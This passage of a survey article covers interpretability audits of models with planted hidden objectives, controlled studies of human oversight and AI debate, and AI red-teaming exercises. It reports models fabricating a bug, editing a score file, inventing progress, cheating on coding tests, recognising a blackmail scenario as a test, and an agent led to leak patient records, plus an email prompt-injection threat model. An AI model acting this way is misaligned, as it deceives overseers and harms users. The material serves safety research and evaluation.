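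Autoencoders did help in some cases. With chat alone, the agent found one document-trained model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With an autoencoder, which showed it features about regulation and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8 runs, but with two of the varied-prompt tools it succeeded in 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

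Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool produces the right evidence but its user fails to draw the right conclusion. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable investigator might narrow the gap. The result therefore reflects what this agent could do with white-box evidence more than the value of the evidence itself.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model, a problem that a real auditor would face, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent gets ten guesses. The planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a fault that developed gradually in ordinary training could be more diffuse.

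### Words that a model has not written

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, described a cheaper way of reading activations. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives a list of words that the activations at some point make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. It works as follows:

1. Calculate how a small change to the activations h at one layer would alter the activations at the final layer, for the current token and later ones.
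2. Average the result over many positions in 1,000 varied texts. This gives a matrix J for that layer.
3. Multiply new activations by J, then apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into a score for every token.
4. Read the tokens with the highest scores.

The averaging separates what the activations generally tend to make the model say from their effect in one particular text. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers, though the model wrote neither word.

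They also tested whether what the lens read affected the model's output. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of its activations with the corresponding part for a different item. The part the lens can read accounts for only about 6–7% of the variation in a concept's activations. Replacing it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest. The lens therefore identifies a small part of the activations that has an unusually large influence on what the model reports.

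The most important experiment for safety used a well-known test scenario in which an AI assistant reads in a company's emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The unaltered Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words from the activations, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

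In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often saying that blackmail is wrong. Removing so many directions also disturbs the model, and removing the same number of directions for unrelated words would help show how much of the change came from that disturbance. Even so, the experiment is a serious warning about behavioural tests. A perfect record in 180 runs can depend partly on signs that the scenario is artificial, and an evaluator who reads only the model's decisions would miss this.

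Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, which has a hidden objective. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 readings even when the user asked for 17 times 23, and never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. However, the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who did not know the objective would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

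Another of their models had learned to cheat at programming, and the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" when the model began to answer ordinary coding requests. The lens already showed these words after the model had trained on documents describing cheating, before it had practised cheating itself. The words could partly reflect those documents rather than what the model was about to do.

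The lens can show only concepts that have a one-token name, and it does not show how the words relate to one another. Some of its readings make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also carry out a well-practised misbehaviour without any of it appearing in the lens, so a clean reading cannot establish that a model is not misbehaving.

### Internal evidence in release decisions

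Developers publish system cards that describe new models and the tests they went through. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 discusses an episode that Gurnee and colleagues re-examined with the lens. An auditing program prompted the model to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up interpretability research, and the program returned false search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model did not mention these results and reported invented progress instead.

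The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model processed the results, which suggests that it had correctly treated them as an attack. From the transcript alone, it looks like the model was covering up bad news about its developer. The developer would therefore want to teach the model to tell users about a suspected attack, and still has to deal with the invented progress.

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, lens readings similarly helped to explain misconduct that testers could already see in the transcripts, and made an innocent mistake a less likely explanation. In one case, the model failed to find a fault in a program, inserted one, and set out to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model turned to fabrication. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation"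 as it typed the false figures.

Internal evidence carries much less weight when it is the only ground for calling a model safe. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if their method found no problem, this should change an assessor's mind only slightly. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective, and an audit would find such an objective 22% of the time, the average success rate on the hardest models in AuditBench. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

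0.10 × 0.78 / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

An audit that caught 90% of such objectives would reduce it to about 1%. Both figures assume the audit never raises a false alarm. A positive finding is more useful, because an intervention can then test whether the suspicious feature affects what the model does.

### From the model to the person using it

In another of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and writes that all the pain is gone. At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". If the dose is 1,000 mg, it shows "safe" instead. For an earlier version of the model, not yet trained as an assistant, the lens shows only words such as "pain" and "feels" at both doses.

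This evidence is useful to a developer. If the final answer contained no warning, she would know that the model had represented the danger and that the fault lay somewhere between the assessment and the reply, so teaching it more about drug doses would probably not help. But the activations don't show how a person will respond to the reply. Someone whose pain has gone may see no reason to read past the first line, and experiments with people would be needed to find out whether a clearer warning or an explanation would get him to ring a doctor.

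## Controlled studies of people: human oversight and explanations

"Human oversight" has two meanings in AI safety. In the first, a person supervises a system while it is in use. For example, a radiologist checks the tumours an AI has marked on a scan, or a caseworker reviews an automated decision about a benefit claim. These supervisors could usually do the task themselves, so researchers study whether they notice and correct the system's mistakes.

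The second meaning is scalable oversight, in which researchers give people help, often from another AI, in judging outputs they cannot easily check unaided, typically because the model is better at the task. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that much of this research aims to produce training signals, meaning judgments that developers use to train a model. A patient deciding whether to believe a chatbot faces both problems to some extent, because he has to accept or reject a single answer that he cannot check unaided.

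### What an overseer needs

An overseer needs information about what the system is doing, the competence to recognise an error, time to look for one, the authority to overrule the system, and a reason to use that authority. The information may come from the system's outputs or from methods that read its internals. A nurse who has the first four may still follow a machine she doubts if her managers blame her only when she overrules it.

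In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents weaken several of these things. Agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them, and people who approve one request after another stop paying attention. Their competence may decline too. In 1983 Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to take over. The position paper draws on studies from many fields, but the evidence on agents themselves is still early.

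Even a well-equipped overseer can make the results worse. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and the overseer wrongly overturns 5% of its correct outputs. This costs 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 percentage points of accuracy. If she corrects a share c of the AI's errors, she gains 0.10c. She therefore improves the result only if

0.10c > 0.045, or c > 45%

For an AI with accuracy a and an overseer who overturns a share f of its correct outputs, the condition is

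c > f × a / (1 − a)

If the AI is right 99% of the time and the overseer still overturns 5% of its correct outputs (f), the share of errors she catches (c) would have to exceed 495% for her to help. She would therefore do harm even if she caught every error. She can help only if she overturns fewer than about 1% of correct outputs.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If missing an error does ten times as much damage as overturning a correct output, the required catch rates fall to 4.5% for the first AI and 49.5% for the second. An overseer who lowers a system's average accuracy can still be worth having if she catches the worst errors.

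### People who take advice from an AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare tasks with different scoring, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

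People working with an AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input, so the comparison is a fair test of oversight in the first sense.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the meta-analysis describes, found both patterns with a single design:

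| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is a guess, but it would explain the table. It is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the AI is assumed to be better at the task than the person overseeing it.

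Most of these experiments used older AI that could not generate text or pictures. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. AI agents also did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The individual numbers therefore deserve less trust than those of 2024, although extraction errors would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier result.

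In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that these experiments may differ from the others in other ways too. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had planned such a division, so for years almost all researchers had been testing setups where an AI proposes an answer and a person approves it.

### Automation bias among radiologists

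That arrangement fails partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, summarises the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but the experimenters made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

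The last column of the table weights each group's two scores by the number of correct (28) and wrong (12) suggestions. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%.

| Radiologists | Score when suggestion was right | Score when it was wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

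Only the very experienced group did better than copying the suggestions, and the difference was slight. The formula above gives the same result. This group overturned 17.7% of correct suggestions, so it had to catch at least 41% of the wrong ones to do as well as copying, and it caught 45.5%. The inexperienced group had to catch 47% but caught under 20%.

These figures show how people respond when an AI they have come to trust is wrong. They do not estimate how many cancers radiologists miss because of AI, since a hospital would be unlikely to buy a product that was wrong in 30% of cases. The finding remains relevant as AI improves, and better AI could make the problem worse by giving people more reason to trust it.

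In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings without AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study cannot establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and the experts in Dratsch's study clearly were not.

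### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation here is a reason or display that helps a user judge one output. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations reduce automation bias by helping people notice bad reasoning and reject the conclusion. People judged whether reviews were positive and answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and much weaker than today's. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

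Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update they were associated with a larger gain over people working alone. These results are compatible with Bansal's. If the AI is better than the person at the task, anything that makes the person agree with it more often will raise their score, even if they have become no better at spotting its errors.

People may also need to learn what a good explanation looks like. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations were associated with a gain over the better of human and AI alone in studies that told participants afterwards whether they had been right, and with a loss in studies that did not. Because the studies also differed in many other respects, an experiment would be needed to test whether feedback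 explains the difference.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an explanation helped people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual people on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of people was right on 71.3%. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

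The researchers then gave different groups, averaging 72 people each, different parts of the AI's output for the difficult sentences. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The other versions made no significant difference. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

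The AI's full reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, with scores of up to 86%. But people who saw them did significantly worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong, which cancelled the benefit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation may always defer to the assistant.

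The combined procedure reached 91.3% when the human raters were given evidence. Some of that improvement may be due to practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. Evidence no longer helped them, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores now made them significantly worse.

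### The Swedish mammography trial

The MASAI trial tested AI in a public breast screening programme in Sweden, and the results were far better than one would expect from the experiment with fake suggestions. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

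The AI was mainly used to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. It gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1–9 and two read those scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, whose researchers took part in the trial.

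The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, meaning cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the standard they had set beforehand for calling the AI procedure no worse. They did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

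Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives earlier results from the trial, in which radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI and screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from these extra cancers, not from the small drop in interval cancers, so it matters whether they would ever have caused harm. The European panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

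MASAI is consistent with the meta-analyses, because it compared people who had AI with people who did not, and people with AI usually do better in laboratory studies too. The trial had no group whose mammograms were read by AI alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It does provide some evidence about automation bias. If low risk scores had made radiologists careless, more cancers should have surfaced later, and the trial rules out a large overall increase.

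Other divisions of work carry different risks. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that if an AI sorts the lists, a radiologist could get one with an unusual number of cancers and may unconsciously change her threshold for raising an alarm. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as a third reader and the two radiologists could not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This protects the first readings from automation bias, but two radiologists still have to read every examination.

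### Debate and AI-written critiques

Debate is the best-known proposal for questions that people cannot answer alone. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. Supporters hope that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment. It recruited 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about an obscure scientific or technological development, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange with Claude Opus 4.5 (or two copies of it), and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while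 accuracy with a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is smaller than it looks because the debate group started below 50%. People who merely came to doubt their first answer and then guessed at random would have gained almost nine points. The final scores of the two groups also differ by only nine points, and the percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The statistically significant change within the debate group is better evidence.

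Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had found much the same with claims about COVID-19. Their 68 judges, half of them sceptical of mainstream views, improved in accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. The comparison is cleaner this time because starting scores were similar. A single adviser was dangerous mainly because it talked people out of correct answers. When a consultant argued against a judge who had started out right, the judge stayed right in only 49.3% of sessions.

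A consultant that is wrong half the time is easier to outperform than a real assistant, though, because real assistants are right more often. A user who always agrees with a good one will do well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this harder case with an older OpenAI model that was right on three of every four questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Talking to it raised the accuracy of 192 participants from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have got by copying its answers.

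Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the others on questions where the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall, because they trusted the model less in general. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

Critiques are the other common aid. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI, CriticGPT, to point out errors in computer code. CriticGPT was based on GPT-4 and is now outdated, but the study is still informative about how people and models work together. Contractors with a median of five years' experience spent about 50 minutes on each review and found far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT did, but the model also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who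 started from its critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and made fewer false reports, often by deleting its comments. These contractors helped mainly by rejecting bad criticism, which is easier when you can run the code.

One condition that seems to help across these experiments is evidence the judge can check for herself, such as quotations or code that runs. In earlier work reviewed by Carro and colleagues, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen, but without such an advantage it did not reliably beat a judge who just answered the question. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, two opposing AI verdicts with their reasoning neither helped nor hurt, and plain evidence worked significantly better.

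Combining several people's separate judgments can also improve accuracy. When Carro and colleagues took a confidence-weighted vote among judges after the debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

Replacing the human judges with weaker AIs would be cheaper, but the results were inconsistent. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Such scalable oversight methods are still mostly confined to the laboratory, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

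### Laboratory overseers and working ones

Experimenters need errors to study, so they include many. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of cases in Dratsch's experiment and 25% in Recchia's, and in a debate one side is always wrong. An overseer at work may go weeks without seeing an error. To observe 100 errors from a system that fails once in a thousand cases, researchers would need 100,000 cases, which is about the size of MASAI. Few can run a study that large, and one with frequent errors may overestimate how alert people are when errors are rare.

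Laboratory studies mostly test information and competence. A participant recruited online can overrule the AI with a click, without anyone's permission. She has no queue of patients and doesn't have to justify the decision to a manager, so the experiment leaves out much of what stops real overseers from acting. The experiment also lasts only an hour or two. Attention can lapse over longer periods, as it did for the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, and skills may fade over years. Short experiments can also miss improvement, as Jain and colleagues found when their raters got better with practice.

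Another difficulty in experiments on scalable oversight is that researchers must know the correct answers to score the judges. They therefore choose questions that a human expert can settle and recruit non-experts as judges. This is a sensible stand-in for a future in which nobody knows the answer, but the debaters in these studies were also ordinary chatbots told which side to argue. An AI that had learned to deceive its judges might argue much more persuasively for the wrong side.

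### Article 14 and Green's objection

European law nevertheless relies on human overseers. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

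Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety rules.

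On paper, the law covers most of what an overseer needs. But it sets no minimum for the share of errors she must catch, and she can be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made a more radical objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 of these policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a tool it would otherwise have had to reject by saying that an official will check the results, and the official then takes the blame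 when something goes wrong. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before a democratic body approves its use.

Mitchell and colleagues largely share Green's diagnosis, but they propose improving overseers' working conditions with deliberate pauses at important decisions, staff rotation to protect attention, and work that maintains their skills. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that design can matter, but that a good design may not work well for long.

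Defenders of the EU's approach can also point out that oversight is only one of its requirements. The Act separately requires risk management, accuracy and robustness, so a provider cannot lawfully use human oversight to excuse a bad system. This answers Green's objection in law, but an organisation may still relax its other checks because it believes the overseer will catch any remaining errors. Another reply is that removing the overseer could leave a wrongly rejected applicant with nobody able to reverse the decision. Where such errors are serious, even an overseer who catches a small share of them may be worth employing.

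None of these replies removes the need for the evidence Green demands, and the MASAI trial shows that such evidence can be gathered. A hospital that copies the trial's division of work can cite results from more than 100,000 women. A welfare office that asks a clerk to approve an algorithm's fraud alerts would need its own trial, starting by measuring how often the clerk overturns correct alerts and catches false ones.

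## Red-teaming exercises

Red-teamers look for errors that may be unknown to everyone, whereas researchers in the oversight experiments often planted the errors themselves and counted how many of them people caught.

Red-teaming comes from military war games, in which some officers play the enemy. American exercises during the Cold War used red for the enemy. Computer-security specialists adopted the idea to test networks. A red team tries to break in as a criminal or a spy would, then tells the owner how it did so. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from war games through cybersecurity to AI, and argues that in AI it has concentrated too heavily on models.

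Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recount in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. At first the team mainly looked for ordinary security vulnerabilities and attacked classifiers. Once the company began selling products built on language models, the team also had to test for harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm, which made its findings harder to interpret. A tester who breaks into a database can usually demonstrate the attack, repeat it and judge its severity. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, the tester may not know what caused it or how likely it is to happen again, and her colleagues may not agree that it was harmful.

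### One exercise from start to finish

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a red-teaming exercise in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises tests of AI by outsiders. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes most of the steps in the exercise.

The organisers first chose to look for cultural stereotypes. Their threat model did not include an attacker, because testers had to write as ordinary users would. The instructions gave an example of a bad prompt, which asked for a story about a Japanese woman who fails at work because women are less capable. In the example of a good prompt, the user asks for advice on telling the boss that the firm perhaps should not keep a new co-worker, Nabiki, who may soon be pregnant. A model that helps write this message contributes to discrimination, even though the user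 never asked for a stereotype.

In two online workshops, testers from nine Asian countries gave examples of bias in their own countries and voted on which kinds worried them most. The Indian testers put caste first. The Vietnamese testers included age, because age prejudice in Vietnam tends to be against the young. The organisers had started the discussion from a benchmark designed for the United States. Its nine categories of bias do not include caste.

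Partner institutes helped find 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, who came to Singapore in November. Most were not AI experts, so the organisers trained them first. Another 308 people, from seven countries, took part online in December.

The testers had roughly the access of an ordinary customer. They chatted with the models through a web page, which used code names so that a brand's reputation would not influence them. Each country tested three of the four models (Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Aya 23 and SEA-LION). An attempt could use at most three prompts. A success earned three points if it took one prompt and one point if it took three, with bonuses for originality and for covering several kinds of bias.

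Testers flagged each answer they considered biased and gave a reason. Trained annotators then accepted or rejected each flag. In the November session, each country had its own annotator for its language, and IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English answers.

| Round | Testers | Flagged answers | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person, November | 54 | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |
| Online, December | 308 | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |

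Testers could gain points by flagging borderline answers, so some rejections were expected. Even so, annotators rejected two in five flagged answers, and stricter or more lenient annotators would have produced a noticeably different total.

IMDA reports that 86.1% of the successes in the November session needed only one prompt, and concludes that bias is not hard to find in everyday use. The conclusion is plausible, but the scoring contributed to the figure by awarding three times as many points for a success that took one prompt as for one that took three. Prompts that put a stereotype positively, for example by asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes and English for 30.6%. These shares do not measure how often a model fails in either, and different people judged the two sets of answers.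 IMDA treats the results as indicative.

It was then up to the models' developers to repair them. IMDA planned to turn the data into a benchmark so that developers could retest a repaired model automatically. Passing it would be fairly weak evidence that a repair worked in general, since the retrained Go programs learned to avoid known versions of a trap but lost to new ones. Microsoft was more thorough with its Phi-3 language models, alternating red-teaming and repair for several rounds. Each round of testing can also catch faults that the previous repair introduced.

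### What different testers find

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. It plans each operation by starting with a possible harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Its threat model lists the system, the person the testers imitate, the methods, the weakness and the impact. For an assistant that summarises email, the person might be a scammer who hides instructions in a message. The weakness might be that the model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from other text, and the impact might be a malicious link in the summary. The person need not be hostile; in one operation, the testers imitated users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one.

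Testers inside a company can examine parts of a product that customers never see. In an AI application for processing video, Microsoft's team found an outdated copy of an ordinary video program that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. No test of the AI model would have revealed this flaw. In another operation, the team combined several weaknesses to extract private user data. Many of the team's successful attacks were simple ones that testers wrote by hand.

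In-house teams have other weaknesses. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) lists three common criticisms: the testers know too much about what they are testing, use the developer's categories of harm instead of the users', and are too similar to one another. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a developer has a reason not to look for some dangers also applies here.

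Outside experts are most useful where a layperson cannot judge the answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can score answers for hate speech or explicit content, but is less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical and biological weapons. They had to bring in specialists for some red-teaming operations.

Cultural and linguistic knowledge also matters, but the evidence on language is mixed. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Although the final stage of training was in English only, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. In Singapore, most successful attacks were in regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Redteaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI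 applications leak data. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that protection was again weaker in regional languages than in English. The results may differ because Chinese, Spanish and Dutch have plenty of written text to train on, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not claim that their result holds for languages with less. The type of harm may also matter, since a model can recognise a request for a weapon in Chinese but miss what people in Shanghai find insulting.

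Public events bring in many more people but give each of them little time. The best-known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with White House backing. The organisers counted 2,244 participants and more than 165,000 messages, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Participants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, as *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* describes, and the winners received a graphics card. The tasks covered false information, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

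That averages about 74 messages per person, or three or four per task for someone who tried them all. Such an event will find faults that many people can trigger quickly, but it is a poor way to find one that takes a week of work. This event also produced only single examples of bad behaviour, and ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* noted that the report on the results did not claim to settle how common such behaviour is. The organisers accepted this criticism. For the following year's event, AI Village asked hackers for documented reports of flaws, explaining in *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* that single samples show where to look but are not a proper evaluation. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found the second event less flashy and closer to a realistic evaluation.

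Contests can also cover AI agents, which can fail through their actions as well as their words. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a large public competition on Gray Swan Arena, an online platform where people attack AI systems for prize money. In one successful attack, a participant got an assistant to look up and disclose another patient's medical records. Prize money attracts skilled attackers, who can work for much longer than 50 minutes. The organisers add the attacks to benchmarks and live model rankings, so later models face them too. However, competitors will mostly look for failures that win prizes, and faults outside the contest's rules can go unreported even if someone notices them.

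Automated tools can try far more attacks than people can. Microsoft's PyRIT produces variations on a prompt, runs known kinds of attack and scores the answers. Testers need to repeat prompts because the same one can get a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times, with descriptions such as "a secretary" and "a boss", and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Even so, if a prompt produces a harmful result 2% of the time, 50 tries will miss it in 36% of cases (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Automation makes thousands of tries practical, but somebody must first decide what counts as harm, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not want automation to replace people in that role.

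### Three tests of the same application

The US standards agency NIST combined red-teaming with other tests in a pilot of its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals, and planning trips. The tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious ones. For example, spoilers represented private or dangerous information, and invented landmarks represented confident falsehoods in general.

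Each application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, evaluators used a short fixed list of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for a purpose of their own, such as planning a meal to suit their diet, and then filled in a questionnaire. Withholding permitted information also counted as breaking the rules, so an application could not pass by refusing everything. Any adult living in the United States could join the public red-teaming event held with the pilot, and Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled.

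NIST's full pilot report gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
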